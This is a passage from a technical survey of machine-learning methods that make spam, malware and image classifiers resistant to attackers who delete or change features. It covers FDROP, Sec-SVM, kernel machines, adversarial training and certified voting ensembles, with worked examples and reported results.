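The test pixels were deleted at random, though, so this experiment doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who chooses them. Because most randomly deleted pixels matter little, the best K was also smaller than the number deleted. With 50 pixels missing, accuracy at telling 4s from 7s improved only until K reached 25. Globerson and Roweis chose K using separate images with the same number of missing pixels, which isn't possible for an operator who can't predict how many will be missing.

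The spam experiments, again with 50 training examples, used a public collection of 4,601 emails with 57 features and a private collection of 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox with 185 features. On the public collection, FDROP beat the SVM even when no features were deleted. On the private one, it did better with up to 20 features deleted. Beyond that, both classifiers did no better than always guessing the more common class.

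The most convincing result is in the 2008 chapter, where nobody deleted anything artificially. The training set consisted of 4,000 emails from one inbox, and the test set of 7,500 emails from three others. With 206,908 words as features, the original quadratic program would have needed more than 800 million variables. The new algorithm could handle it:

| Method | Accuracy | Area under the ROC curve |
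|---|---|---|
| SVM | 77.20% | 90.02% |
| FDROP, K = 14 | 86.63% | 94.03% |

The area under the ROC curve measures how well the scores rank spam above legitimate email across all thresholds. These gains came from handling differences between inboxes, not from handling evasion. According to the chapter in Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, worst-case training can lower accuracy when features don't disappear or training data is plentiful. The chapter recommends including K = 0, the ordinary SVM, among the settings to try.

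### A budget for the adversary and a cap on the weights

Dekel and colleagues kept the game but changed the adversary's limit. Each feature j has a value v_j, and the adversary may delete any set of features whose values add up to at most N. If all values are 1, the adversary may delete at most N features. They also replaced the L2 penalty with an L-infinity limit, which suits sparse attacks and prevents any weight from exceeding C in absolute value.

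Training minimises the average of the losses ξᵢ, subject to a condition for every example and every set J of features that the adversary could leave in place:

yᵢ (b + Σ w_j xᵢⱼ) ≥ V(J)/P − ξᵢ

The sum runs over the features in J, V(J) is their total value, and P is the value left after the largest permitted deletion. The required margin depends on how much the adversary deletes. With ten features of value 1 and N = 2, the margin is 1 when eight features remain and 1.25 when all ten do. A real attacker may delete less than the limit allows, and this rule makes the classifier more confident when that happens.

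This is a linear program, but it has a condition for every possible deletion. Duality again reduces it to a manageable size, with the numbers of variables and conditions proportional to the number of examples times the number of features. The smaller program is exact if every feature's value is 0 or 1 and N is a whole number. With other values, its adversary can delete a fraction of one feature, which makes the adversary slightly too strong. For inputs of length at most 1, this raises the optimal average loss by at most C.

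General solvers were too slow even for the smaller program, so Dekel and colleagues wrote their own. Its running time grows linearly with the number of examples and with the square of the number of features. For the full set of handwritten digits, it needed a server with 16 GB of memory, which was a lot at the time.

### What the risk bound guarantees

FDROP came without a proof that its resistance carries over from training examples to new ones. Dekel and colleagues supplied one for their linear program, assuming no bias and features between −1 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples, the error rate on new inputs, after the worst permitted deletion from each, is at most

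L + √(2Lβ/(m − 1)) + 2β/(m − 1)

β = ln(m/δ) + Σⱼ ln max(4PC/(κv_j), 1)

L is the share of training examples that some permitted deletion pushes below a safety margin, and κ sets the size of that margin. The attacker may know the weights.

Each feature adds a term to β, so the bound is useful only with many more examples than features. With 4,601 examples, 57 features of value 1, N = 5, C = 1, κ = 1 and δ = 0.05, β is about 316 and the bound is about 14% if no training example falls below the safety margin. A tighter version of the theorem gives about 7%. But no classifier can reach the safety margin unless PC is at least κ, so when all features have equal values, each adds at least ln 4 to β. With more features than examples, even the tighter version therefore can't guarantee an error rate below 75%. This limit applies to Drebin's original dataset, which had about four times as many features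 as apps.

The bound also concerns the average over future inputs, so unlike some of the voting methods, it does not provide a certificate for any particular email or app.

Dekel and colleagues extended the analysis to features replaced by random noise. Suppose the noise lies between −1 and 1, averages zero and affects N features. If the untouched features leave a margin of at least C√(2N ln(1/ε)), the noise changes the decision with probability at most ε. The required margin grows only with the square root of N because random values partly cancel. The result covers accidents such as a greasy smudge on a fingerprint scanner, an example from the first version of their paper. It doesn't cover an attacker who chooses the new values, since those needn't cancel.

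### Learning from one example at a time

To avoid the large program altogether, Dekel and colleagues adapted the Perceptron, a classic algorithm that adjusts its weights after each example. Their version works as follows:

1. The adversary deletes the set of features that causes the greatest loss under the current weights.
2. If the loss is positive, the algorithm adds y · τ · x_j to the weight of every remaining feature, where τ is a fixed step size. The weights of the deleted features stay the same.
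3. It cuts any weight that exceeds C in absolute value back to C.
4. After the last example, it averages all the weight vectors it has gone through.

Step 2 spreads the weight because the adversary deletes the features that already contribute most to an example. Those features gain no weight from that example, while the others do.

The algorithm needs only one example in memory at a time. Its own guarantee is that, for inputs with an L1 norm of at most 1, the expected worst-case loss exceeds that of the best classifier with the same cap by an amount that shrinks roughly as √(n/m), where n is the number of features.

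### Tests with deliberately chosen deletions

In one artificial test, Dekel and colleagues started with 1,000 examples and 20 ordinary features, and flipped 20% of the labels so that these features could no longer predict them perfectly. They then added two exact copies of the label as features. Each copy had a value of 10, each ordinary feature had a value of 1, and N was 20, enough to delete both copies. With one copy missing at test time, neither the SVM nor the linear program made any errors. With both missing, the SVM's error rate rose to 47.7%, almost the same as guessing, because it had put essentially all its weight on the two copies. The linear program's error rate was 22%, close to the best possible.

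Unlike Globerson and Roweis, they also ran chosen deletions on real data. For each test example, the simulated attacker ranked features by their contribution divided by their value and deleted them in that order until it had used up the budget. The extended paper compares both new algorithms with an SVM and with a faster version of FDROP on four datasets:

| Dataset | Examples | Features | Result under chosen deletion |
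|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 569 | 10 | about equal to FDROP, better than the SVM |
| Spam | 4,601 | 57 | about equal to FDROP, better than the SVM |
| USPS handwritten digits | 9,298 | 256 | better than both |
| MNIST handwritten digits | 70,000 | 784 | better than both |

Dekel and colleagues attribute the pattern to redundancy. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a classifier that spreads its weight can lose many of them, whereas few of the ten medical measurements can substitute for one another. When the chosen features were replaced with noise instead of zeros, the methods were about equally good on the breast cancer data, and the ranking on the other datasets was similar. The linear program tended to do better against deletion and the Perceptron against noise.

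These results depend heavily on the value assigned to each feature, which determines how much of the attacker's budget is used up by removing it. Dekel and colleagues based this value on how much information the feature alone gives about the label, so removing the most informative pixels used up more of the budget. When all MNIST pixels were assigned the same value, even small budgets ruined every classifier, including the new ones. Dekel and colleagues argue that a designer could protect important pixels with more reliable sensors. This is reasonable for a camera, but a spammer may find the most informative words just as easy to remove as any others.

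### Training on random deletions

A simpler approach is to delete features at random during training. Dropout, a common technique for neural networks, sets a random selection of inputs or internal units to zero at each training step. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues, 2014) shows how to train linear classifiers without this random sampling. The method computes the average loss over all possible random deletions, as if the training set contained infinitely many damaged copies of each example.

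Suppose each feature disappears with probability q, and the features that remain are divided by 1 − q so that the average score doesn't change. With squared error as the loss, the average for one example is

(w·x − y)² + q/(1 − q) · Σ w_j² x_j²

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is an L2 penalty that is stronger for features with large values. Other losses require different formulas, some approximate, but training time still grows linearly with the number of examples.

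Random deletion often improves accuracy on intact data as well. On Amazon product reviews, it cut the error rate by up to 22%, and deleting 80% to 90% of the words worked best. It also made handwritten-digit classifiers much more accurate when random pixels were missing at test time.

Average-case training guarantees much less against an attacker. In the artificial test with two copies of the label, if training deletes each feature with probability 0.1, both copies are missing from only 1% of the damaged examples. A classifier that relies entirely on the copies has to guess on those examples and gets half wrong, so its average error is 0.5%. That leaves little error for training to reduce by using the 20 weaker features. But an attacker who deletes both copies every time raises the error to about 50%.

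At q = 0.9, both copies would be missing from 81% of the damaged examples, so training would have to use the other features. High deletion rates may therefore give considerable protection. But a low average loss doesn't rule out a high loss under one particular deletion, because that deletion may be very rare in training. The squared-error formula is another reason to doubt this protection, since L2 penalties match dense attacks better than sparse ones.

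Worst-case training covers every deletion of up to K features, random or chosen, but it becomes useless when many features fail. If half of the 784 pixels in an image disappear at random, enough of the digit usually remains to recognise it, but an adversary who could choose which 392 pixels to delete could erase all the ink. Van der Maaten and colleagues defend their approach partly by arguing that worst cases are much rarer in practice, which is true of failing sensors but much less so of spam.

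### Neural networks and the search for sparse attacks

All the worst-case methods above rely on the contributions in a linear classifier adding up. Sorting those contributions therefore finds the worst deletion, at least when every feature counts equally toward the limit on deletions. In a neural network, the effect of changing one feature depends on the others. Adversarial training therefore has to search for a damaging change to each training example, and if the search misses the worst one, the network doesn't learn to withstand it.

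Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, examined how badly this can fail. In their main tests, networks sorted small photographs into ten classes, and the attacker could set any 20 of the 1,024 pixels to any colour. They tested the networks against a combination of the strongest known sparse attacks.

Sparse attacks are hard to search for because the permitted changes don't form a convex set. If two changes each affect 20 pixels, their average may affect 40, so a search that moves gradually from one change to another keeps leaving the permitted set. The usual remedy is to take more search steps. The basic method correctly classified 36.2% of attacked images when it used 20 steps per training image, and none when it used one.

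Testing with the one-step attack alone would not have revealed this failure. The network correctly classified 77.5% of unaltered images and 90.4% of images altered by that attack. It had learned to handle the one-step attack but nothing stronger, a problem known as catastrophic overfitting. This also happens in training against dense attacks, because the simulated changes are the wrong size. Existing remedies mostly adjust that size, so they didn't solve the problem here, where the one-step attack chose the wrong pixels.

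Zhong and colleagues also found that the training loss is unusually jagged. A tiny adjustment to the network can switch the worst change to a different set of pixels, which abruptly changes the direction training should take. FDROP's loss has similar kinks where one feature overtakes another, but an algorithm can still find the best weights because the loss is convex. This isn't guaranteed for a network, whose loss is generally not convex.

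Their method, Fast-LS-l0, smooths the loss in two ways. It trains on a mixture of unaltered and attacked images, and it replaces all-or-nothing labels with softer ones based on the network's own predictions. It also adds random noise to the training images. The results on the small photographs were:

| Training method | Search steps | Correct, unaltered | Correct, attacked | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
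| Basic adversarial training | 20 | 84.5% | 36.2% | 5 h 16 min |
| With a mixed loss (sTRADES) | 20 | 89.8% | 61.7% | 5 h 30 min |
| sTRADES with further smoothing and noise | 20 | 82.2% | 65.5% | 5 h 22 min |
| Fast-LS-l0 | 1 | 82.5% | 63.0% | 50 min |

Smoothing thus made up for most of the missing search steps. It also helped the slower method, but somewhat reduced accuracy on unaltered images. On larger photographs, where the attack could change 200 pixels, training took 44 hours instead of more than 320.

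These percentages depend on the attacks used to measure them, and those attacks face the same search problem as training. The network from basic 20-step training still classified about 75% of images correctly under each of three white-box attacks, but a black-box attack cut that to 36.2%. A white-box attacker should do at least as well, so the higher figures result from a poor search. Zhong and colleagues left two older sparse attacks out of their comparison because they almost never succeeded against these networks. The 63% for Fast-LS-l0 is likewise only an upper limit on its accuracy under the worst 20-pixel change.

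## Capping the weight of each feature

Training against worst-case changes requires finding a damaging change for every training example, which is difficult in neural networks. Limiting the weights avoids this search. Dekel and colleagues had included such a limit in their linear program, alongside the simulated deletions. In their Android study, Demontis and colleagues left out the deletions and added weight limits to an ordinary SVM. They called the result Sec-SVM (secure SVM).

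### The Sec-SVM objective

Sec-SVM minimises the standard SVM's objective, the L2 penalty plus C times the total hinge loss, but every weight must stay between a lower and an upper limit:

l_j ≤ w_j ≤ u_j

The negative lower limit restrains features that suggest a benign app, and the positive upper limit restrains suspicious features. The bias has no limits.

The limits keep the largest absolute weight small, and the hinge loss keeps the scores from shrinking along with it, so more features have to contribute to each decision.

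An L-infinity penalty would have a similar effect, but it treats all features alike. Demontis and colleagues preferred separate limits because a designer can vary them between groups of features, depending on how attackers can change those features. In their experiments, they used the same two limits for every feature. The problem remains convex, so training can still find the best weights. The L2 term still influences how features share the weight within the limits. As the limits tighten, more weights end up exactly at one of them.

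### One training step

Sec-SVM learns by stochastic gradient descent, a standard method for large datasets that estimates the slope of the objective from a few random training examples at a time. Training starts from random weights within the limits and then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random subset of the training examples and find those whose margin yᵢ f(xᵢ) is below 1.
2. Compute the slope for each weight, w_j − C · Σ yᵢ xᵢⱼ, where the sum runs over the examples found in step 1. The slope for the bias is −C · Σ yᵢ.
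3. Move each weight and the bias against its slope, by the slope times a step size.
4. Set any weight that has crossed a limit back to that limit.

Step 4 is called projection because it moves the weights to the nearest point that satisfies all the limits. It takes little computation because the algorithm can check each weight separately. The step size shrinks over time, and at each iteration the algorithm tries several multiples of it. Training stops when the objective barely changes from one iteration to the next.

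In this example, the toy spam filter's four word weights must stay between −0.5 and 0.5, with C = 1 and a step size of 0.2. Training has reached the weights in the table below and draws a single spam email, which contains "winner" and "free". The email scores 0.45 + 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.55, which is below 1, so it contributes to the slopes.

| | In the email | Before | Slope | After the step | After projection |
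|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "winner" | yes | 0.45 | −0.55 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| "free" | yes | 0.30 | −0.70 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| "invoice" | no | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| "meeting" | no | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| Bias | – | −0.20 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Without the limits, the email would now score exactly 1.00 and no longer affect the slopes. With them it scores 0.94, so training raises the weights further if it draws the same email again. "Winner" can't go above the limit of 0.50, but "free" rises from 0.44 to that limit too. The cap therefore makes the classifier rely less on the strongest feature and more on others that occur in the same emails. The bias also rises, to 0.20, but in real training the legitimate emails would lower it again.

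### Choosing the limits

Limits that are too tight reduce accuracy, and limits that are too loose have no effect. To choose between them, Demontis and colleagues trained a classifier with each candidate pair of limits and calculated

detection rate without attack + λ · average detection rate under attack

Both rates are at 1% false positives. The average covers white-box attacks that change one feature, two features, and so on up to a maximum. The simulated attacker could add any feature but could remove only those in an app's code, not those in its manifest. The candidate limits were 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for the upper limit and −0.1, −0.5 and −1 for the lower one, giving nine pairs. The rates came from five-fold cross-validation, which splits the training data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four.

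They set λ to 0.01, a very cautious value. A detection rate can't exceed 1, so the attack term adds at most 0.01 to the total. The chosen pair therefore can't fall more than one percentage point behind the best pair on unaltered apps, however much security it offers. A designer more worried about evasion could raise λ and might get tighter limits.

The procedure favoured a looser limit for suspicious features than for benign ones. Sec-SVM's largest absolute weight averaged 0.5, and the only candidate for the lower limit closer to zero was −0.1, so the lower limit was probably −0.1 in most cases. If so, adding a benign feature lowers an app's score by at most 0.1, while removing a suspicious one lowers it by up to 0.5. An app that scores 1 would still be flagged after any ten additions, but three removals might be enough to evade detection. This suits Android malware, where adding features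 is usually easier than removing them.

### Results on Android malware

The main test used 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps from the Drebin collection. An app counted as malicious if at least five virus scanners flagged it, and as benign if none did. In each of ten runs, Demontis and colleagues drew 60,000 apps at random. They trained the classifiers on half of these apps and used the other half as data for attackers who didn't have the real training set. The remaining apps, almost 67,000, formed the test set. All classifiers used 10,000 selected features.

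They compared Sec-SVM with the plain SVM and with an ensemble that averages the weights of 50 SVMs. On unaltered apps, the ensemble had the best detection rate, above 96% at 1% false positives. The plain SVM came next, and Sec-SVM was only slightly worse.

The order changed against a white-box attacker. The plain SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after the attacker changed two features per app, while Sec-SVM's fell that far only after fifteen changes. Demontis and colleagues call this roughly a tenfold improvement, but the ratio is 7.5. The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in the plain SVM, 1 in the ensemble and 0.5 in Sec-SVM, which alone would suggest a fivefold gain for Sec-SVM over the plain SVM. Sec-SVM's tighter limit on benign features may explain part of the gap between 5 and 7.5, since it makes adding features less useful to the attacker.

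The attacker also targeted different features against Sec-SVM than against the plain SVM. Against the plain SVM, the attacker most often changed a function call for reading text messages, which only 2.4% of malware contains. This call had 0.25% of the total absolute weight, 25 times an equal share among the 10,000 features. In Sec-SVM it had less than 0.02%, and the attacker hardly ever changed it. There, the attacker most often removed a call that looks up the phone's network operator, which had only 0.04% of the weight but occurs in 46% of malware. When weights are nearly equal, how often the attacker changes a feature depends mostly on how common the feature is.

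Sec-SVM also had a clear advantage against attackers who knew the features and the learning algorithm but had to train a substitute classifier on their own data. Attackers who knew only the features did less damage to begin with. They imitated benign apps by comparing how often each feature occurs in malicious and benign apps. Demontis and colleagues concede that Sec-SVM may not perform well enough against the two better-informed kinds of attacker. They suggest retraining often and varying the sources of training data, so that attackers can't learn the weights precisely.

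### Obfuscated apps and the manifest-only variant

Malware authors may also disguise their code without knowing anything about the detector. To test this, Demontis and colleagues used DexGuard, a commercial tool that developers use to protect legitimate apps from reverse engineering. They applied seven combinations of its techniques to about 1,500 malicious apps, producing about 10,500 disguised ones. At a 1% false positive rate, no classifier's detection rate fell below 90%. Sec-SVM did about as well as the ensemble, and the plain SVM was typically worse.

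The disguises had little effect because most of them left in place the system functions that Drebin looks for. Encrypting whole sections of code had the most effect, but even that left the manifest mostly intact. The result may also look somewhat better than it should, because the original versions of some of these malicious apps were in the Drebin collection that supplied the training data.

Demontis and colleagues also trained a variant of Sec-SVM that used only features from the manifest, whose entries attackers can't easily remove. Like the full version, it had 10,000 features and a largest weight of about 0.5. It was significantly worse than the full version at detecting unaltered malware. It also tended to do worse on disguised apps, although the disguises hardly changed the manifest. Of its features, 8,904 were names of app components and only 243 were permissions. Developers largely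 choose component names themselves, so most of these features are probably weak evidence of what an app does. A detector that discards every feature attackers can remove therefore loses a lot of evidence.

### Penalising the largest weight

The L-infinity SVM limits weights without requiring the designer to pick a number. It minimises

‖w‖∞ + C · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

so the constant C determines the largest weight. An explicit limit at the resulting value would allow the same solution. Unlike Sec-SVM, this classifier has no L2 term, and raising a weight costs nothing until it exceeds the largest one. Most weights therefore rise to the maximum. The problem is also simpler to solve, because it is a linear program.

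The spam and PDF experiments in which Demontis and colleagues found this classifier the most secure under sparse attacks also included the elastic net, a mix of the L1 and L2 penalties. Russu (2017), in *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, a doctoral thesis, also gives the share of zero weights and the evenness E₂ for each classifier. Dividing E₂ by the share of non-zero weights gives the evenness among the features that the classifier actually uses:

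| Penalty | Zero weights, PDF | E₂, PDF | E₂ of non-zero weights, PDF | Zero weights, spam | E₂, spam | E₂ of non-zero weights, spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 (standard) | 0% | 0.47 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.37 | 0.4 |
| L-infinity | 0% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 4% | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| L1 | 91% | 0.02 | 0.2 | 86% | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| Elastic net | 55% | 0.13 | 0.3 | 67% | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| Octagonal | 69% | 0.29 | 0.9 | 12% | 0.88 | 1.0 |

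The octagonal penalty, which mixes L1 with L-infinity, selects a subset of the features and gives them nearly equal weights. The L1 penalty and the elastic net also select a subset, but they weight its features very unevenly. The octagonal penalty's more even weights help explain why its classifier has good security on PDF files despite a low E₂, which results from its many zero weights.

The large difference between the octagonal results on PDF files and on spam reflects how Demontis and colleagues tuned the classifiers. They maximised a measure of accuracy plus a bonus for evenness and a bonus for zero weights. The two bonuses counted equally for PDF files, but evenness counted double for spam. With that setting the octagonal classifier used 88% of the words and was almost an L-infinity SVM. A designer who needs a short list of features therefore has to decide how much security to give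 up for it, since the penalty doesn't determine that.

### Extending the idea to kernel machines

A linear classifier can't represent combinations of features, such as two permissions that are suspicious only together. A kernel machine can, by comparing an input with the training examples. Its score is

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b

where k measures similarity, and αᵢ is positive for malicious examples and negative for benign ones. Many of them are zero. Such a classifier has no weight per feature that a designer could cap.

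Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, looked for other ways to limit how fast the score can fall. They wanted training to demand no more computation than for an ordinary kernel machine. The thesis sets out the reasoning for two common kernels:

| Kernel | Similarity of x and x′ | Recommended against |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | exp(−γ · L1 distance) | sparse attacks |
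| RBF | exp(−γ · squared L2 distance) | dense attacks |

The constant γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. If an attacker flips n yes/no features, the L1 distance to any training example grows by at most n, so similarity to a malicious example stays at or above e^(−γn) times its original value. After ten changes, that is at least 37% of the original value with γ = 0.1 and at least 90% with γ = 0.01. A smaller γ makes the score less sensitive to changes but makes it harder for the classifier to tell similar inputs apart.

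Russu uses this inequality to derive a limit on the total fall in score, but the derivation also applies it to benign examples, where the inequality runs in the wrong direction. An attacker can also lower the score by moving closer to benign examples, and the formula doesn't account for that. The formula is useful for choosing a kernel, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum number of changes.

These two kernels are identical for yes/no features, because the L1 distance and the squared L2 distance both equal the number of features that differ. The recommendation matters for counts, such as the number of keywords in a PDF file, and for pixel values.

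Kernel machines have one advantage over linear classifiers. A linear score keeps falling as an attacker adds benign features, however strange the result looks. With either of these kernels, the score returns to the bias b when an input is far from all training examples. If b is zero or above, the classifier treats such an input as malicious, so the attacker has to make malware fairly similar to known benign examples to evade detection.

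### Unequal costs for errors

Russu and colleagues also tried penalizing training errors on malicious and benign examples differently. They reasoned that evasion changes only malicious inputs, so the two classes need different amounts of protection. Unequal penalties can move the boundary away from the malicious examples, but this may cause more false alarms.

Unequal costs mattered little for linear classifiers in two tests, one on 2,500 legitimate and 2,500 spam emails and the other on images of handwritten digits. At a 1% false-positive rate, the choice of penalty had a large effect, and unequal costs added only slightly to it.

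The effect was larger for kernel machines. Using PDF files containing JavaScript, 5,000 for training and 5,000 for testing, Russu compared a standard Laplacian machine with one that had unequal costs and one that had a different γ for malicious and benign examples. Both modified versions withstood sparse attacks better than the standard one, and unequal costs worked best. All three were Laplacian machines, so the comparison doesn't show whether they resist evasion better than a linear classifier with capped weights. Tuning them also required simulated attacks, which Russu calls computationally demanding, so the method takes more computation than the training algorithm alone.

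Random forests, which combine many decision trees, need a different remedy because their scores change in jumps. Russu paired a forest with a one-class SVM, a kernel machine that learns only from benign files and flags anything unlike them, and used a second one-class SVM to combine their outputs. On 17,826 PDF files with JavaScript and 6,776 Flash files, the combination was about as accurate as the best forest without an attack. When simulated attackers added content typical of benign files, forests alone lost much of their detection rate, while the combination lost far less. The simulation changed only the feature values and did not build working files.

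### When malware has the same features as benign apps

Weight limits raise the number of changes that evasion requires, but no classifier can raise it above the number of features that separate a malicious app from a benign app it lets through. Suppose the two apps differ in 60 features. An attacker who can change all 60 can give the malicious app the same feature vector as the benign one, so the detector must either let both through or flag both. This limit applies to linear and nonlinear classifiers, however evenly they spread their weights.

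Demontis and colleagues came close to this situation in their simulations. After the simulated attackers had changed many features to imitate benign apps, each group of features was about as common in the malicious apps as in the benign ones, even though the attackers had removed nothing from the manifest. Demontis and colleagues conclude that the weakness in that case lies in the choice of features, and that no learning algorithm could separate the classes well. A similar problem arises when an app downloads or decrypts its malicious code only while running, because Drebin does not extract any features from that code for the classifier to use.

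They also argue that few real attackers could make so many changes without breaking the app or leaving traces that another detector could find. The argument is more plausible for removals than for additions.

More recent results suggest that Sec-SVM fails even when its features could still separate malware from benign apps. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes a competition in which detectors trained on apps from 2017 to 2019 were tested on apps from 2020 to 2022. When attackers altered up to 100 features in real apps, Sec-SVM's detection rate fell from 75% to 12%, and Drebin's from 77% to 4%, according to Wizwand's *Malware Detection on ELSA-RAMD Track 2*. In another part of the competition, all entrants had to use Drebin's features, and a simulated attacker changed those features directly. The winner, a sequence of neural networks called DeepTrust, outperformed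 the next-best entrant by up to 266%. The features must therefore still have distinguished many altered apps from benign ones, unless the attack missed changes that would have worked, which is possible because the attacker could see the detectors' scores but not their inner workings.

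## Combining classifiers that each see part of the features

A learning algorithm can't give weight to a feature it isn't given. Several methods therefore train multiple classifiers, each on only some of the features, and combine the results. One way to combine them is to average the classifiers' scores, which in the linear case produces a single classifier with more even weights. Another is to have the classifiers vote, which can provide a certificate, a proof that changing up to a stated number of features can't alter a given prediction.

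### Averaging linear classifiers

Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, proposed averaging for linear classifiers with yes/no features, such as spam filters. The method draws L random subsets of the features, trains one linear classifier on each subset, and averages the L scores. A feature outside a subset has a weight of zero in that classifier. An average of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so the result is one linear classifier with the weights

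w_j = (w_j⁽¹⁾ + w_j⁽²⁾ + … + w_j⁽ᴸ⁾) / L

Training takes longer, but classifying an email takes no more computation than before.

The weights become more even because a strong feature is missing from some of the subsets, and classifiers trained on those subsets give the weaker features more weight. Suppose training on both words gives "winner" a weight of 2.0 and "free" 0.8. Without "free", "winner" gets 2.2, and without "winner", "free" gets 1.4. If each word is in half of the subsets, independently of the other, the average weight is (2.0 + 2.2)/4 = 1.05 for "winner" and (0.8 + 1.4)/4 = 0.55 for "free". Averaging shrinks both weights, and the scores with them, so the relevant comparison is the ratio of the weights, which falls from 2.5 to 1.9.

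Kolcz and Teo also proposed reweighting, which adjusts each feature's importance according to the output of an initial classifier (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026, *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*). One way to make a feature less important is to shrink its values before training. If "winner" counts as 0.5 instead of 1, it needs a weight of 2 to move the score by 1, and the L2 penalty on a weight of 2 is four times the penalty on a weight of 1. Training therefore tends to rely more on other words. According to the same paper, reweighting made spam filters more resilient with fairly little extra computation.

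### Where averaging helped and where it didn't

Only intuition and some early results supported averaging until Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) tested it more thoroughly in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*. They pointed out that averaging is almost the same as the random subspace method, an established way to raise accuracy. They also tried bagging, which gives every classifier all the features but a different random sample of the training examples. Bagging might also even out the weights, since a feature that seems very useful on the whole training set may seem less useful on some samples.

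Their data came from TREC 2007, a public collection of 75,419 emails. They trained on 20,000 emails and tested on the next 20,000, using 20,000 words as features. In a second experiment, the features were 549 of the yes/no tests that SpamAssassin applies to each email. They used SVMs and logistic regression, another method of training linear classifiers. The table gives the evenness E₁ for a single classifier and for averages of 20, with ranges covering the different sizes of feature subset or training sample:

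| Features and learning method | Single classifier | Random feature subsets | Bagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, logistic regression | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.34–0.35 |
| Words, SVM | 0.23 | 0.24–0.25 | 0.25–0.27 |
| SpamAssassin tests, logistic regression | 0.20 | 0.23–0.29 | 0.19–0.21 |
| SpamAssassin tests, SVM | 0.15 | 0.21–0.43 | 0.14–0.16 |

With words as features, bagging always made the classifier harder for a white-box attacker to evade and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered email. Random feature subsets gave logistic regression a small gain but never helped the SVM, including when its weights became slightly more even. E₁ measures evenness across all 20,000 weights, but the attacker changes only a few dozen words, so the heaviest weights may not have changed much.

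In the SpamAssassin experiments, by contrast, feature subsets almost always helped and bagging made little difference. Biggio and colleagues trace this to nine of SpamAssassin's tests, which report the output of its own text classifier and are far more informative than the rest. With random feature subsets, many classifiers lack some of the nine, while with bagging every classifier gets all of them. Feature subsets therefore seem most useful when a few features dominate.

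Averaging too few classifiers can reduce evenness. With five classifiers that each saw 30% of the words, the evenness of logistic regression fell from 0.31 to 0.26. A given word has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of being in none of the five subsets, which leaves it with no weight. With 20 classifiers, that chance is below 0.1%, and the evenness rose to about 0.34.

SpamAssassin's developers adjust its weights by hand because they don't consider learned weights robust enough. Their default weights had an evenness of 0.60, higher than that of any averaged classifier, and were slightly less accurate on unaltered email than the single classifiers. They were much more robust to white-box attack than a single SVM or logistic regression. When the attacker changed many features, averages over feature subsets were as robust as the default weights, and sometimes more robust.

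The attacker's knowledge made a larger difference than any of this. When the features were words, a white-box attacker needed fewer than 20 changes per email to reduce the performance of single and averaged logistic regression to about four fifths of the maximum. An attacker with a partly wrong ranking of the words needed more than 60 changes for the same effect, and one who picked words at random needed more than 400.

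### From averages to votes

An average of linear classifiers is still linear, so changing a single feature can flip its decision if features can take any value. In a vote, by contrast, each classifier counts once, however extreme its score.

Classifiers that vote may all depend on the same features, so voting alone isn't enough to limit how much a few features can drive the decision. A random forest, a standard voting classifier, consists of decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the examples and limited to a random choice of features at every branching point. In *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, Yang and Chen (2018) trained a forest of 100 trees on a public spam dataset with 57 features. Nine of the features occurred in at least 80 trees, and 22 in at least half. An attacker who changes one of those nine may affect most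 of the votes.

Their remedy, the weighted random forest, discourages trees from branching on features that are easy to exploit. It multiplies each candidate feature's usefulness by a weight, which is lower for features that attackers can change easily and for features with a high "differential ratio". That ratio is the difference between the shares of malicious examples on the two sides of a branching point, multiplied by the share of all training examples that reach it. In Yang and Chen's small example tree, the first question is whether the email contains "remove". Of the emails that do, 89% are spam, compared with 17% of the others, and all emails reach this question, so the ratio is 0.72. A later question about dollar signs splits emails into groups that are 90% and 10% spam, but only 55% of the emails reach it, so its ratio is 0.44. In experiments on spam and network intrusions, the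 full method, which also picks trees at random for each prediction, was more robust than an ordinary random forest. It reduces how often trees share features but doesn't limit how many trees one feature can affect.

### Why disjoint groups give a certificate

A designer can limit the influence of any few features by dividing the features into groups that don't overlap and training one classifier on each group to vote on the decision. A changed feature then affects only one voter. A voter is corrupted if the attacker has changed any of its features, so changing c features corrupts at most c voters, and fewer if some of those features share a group.

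Suppose A voters choose the winning class and B choose the runner-up. The most damaging thing a corrupted voter can do is switch from the winner to the runner-up, which costs the winner one vote and gives the runner-up one. After c such switches the votes are A − c and B + c, so the winner is still ahead if

A − B > 2c

For example, if 25 voters split 20 to 5, the majority leads by 15. Corrupting seven voters can narrow the vote to 13 against 12, which leaves the result unchanged, but corrupting an eighth can reverse it to 12 against 13. The classification of the email or app is therefore certified against any change to up to seven features.

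The proof holds however the voters work, whatever the attacker knows and however far the features move. It also doesn't require a search for damaging changes, which caused trouble in adversarial training of neural networks. But a certified prediction can still be wrong, and if the voters favor the wrong class by 20 to 5, the same seven changes can't correct it.

### An error rate that holds under attack

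Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues (2019), in *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features*, turned the voting condition into a limit on the error rate. They take m test examples that nobody has altered and count how many give the correct class a lead of 2c or less, including those the vote gets wrong. If the attacker can corrupt at most c voters per input, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error rate under attack is no higher than

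(share of test examples with a lead of 2c or less) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

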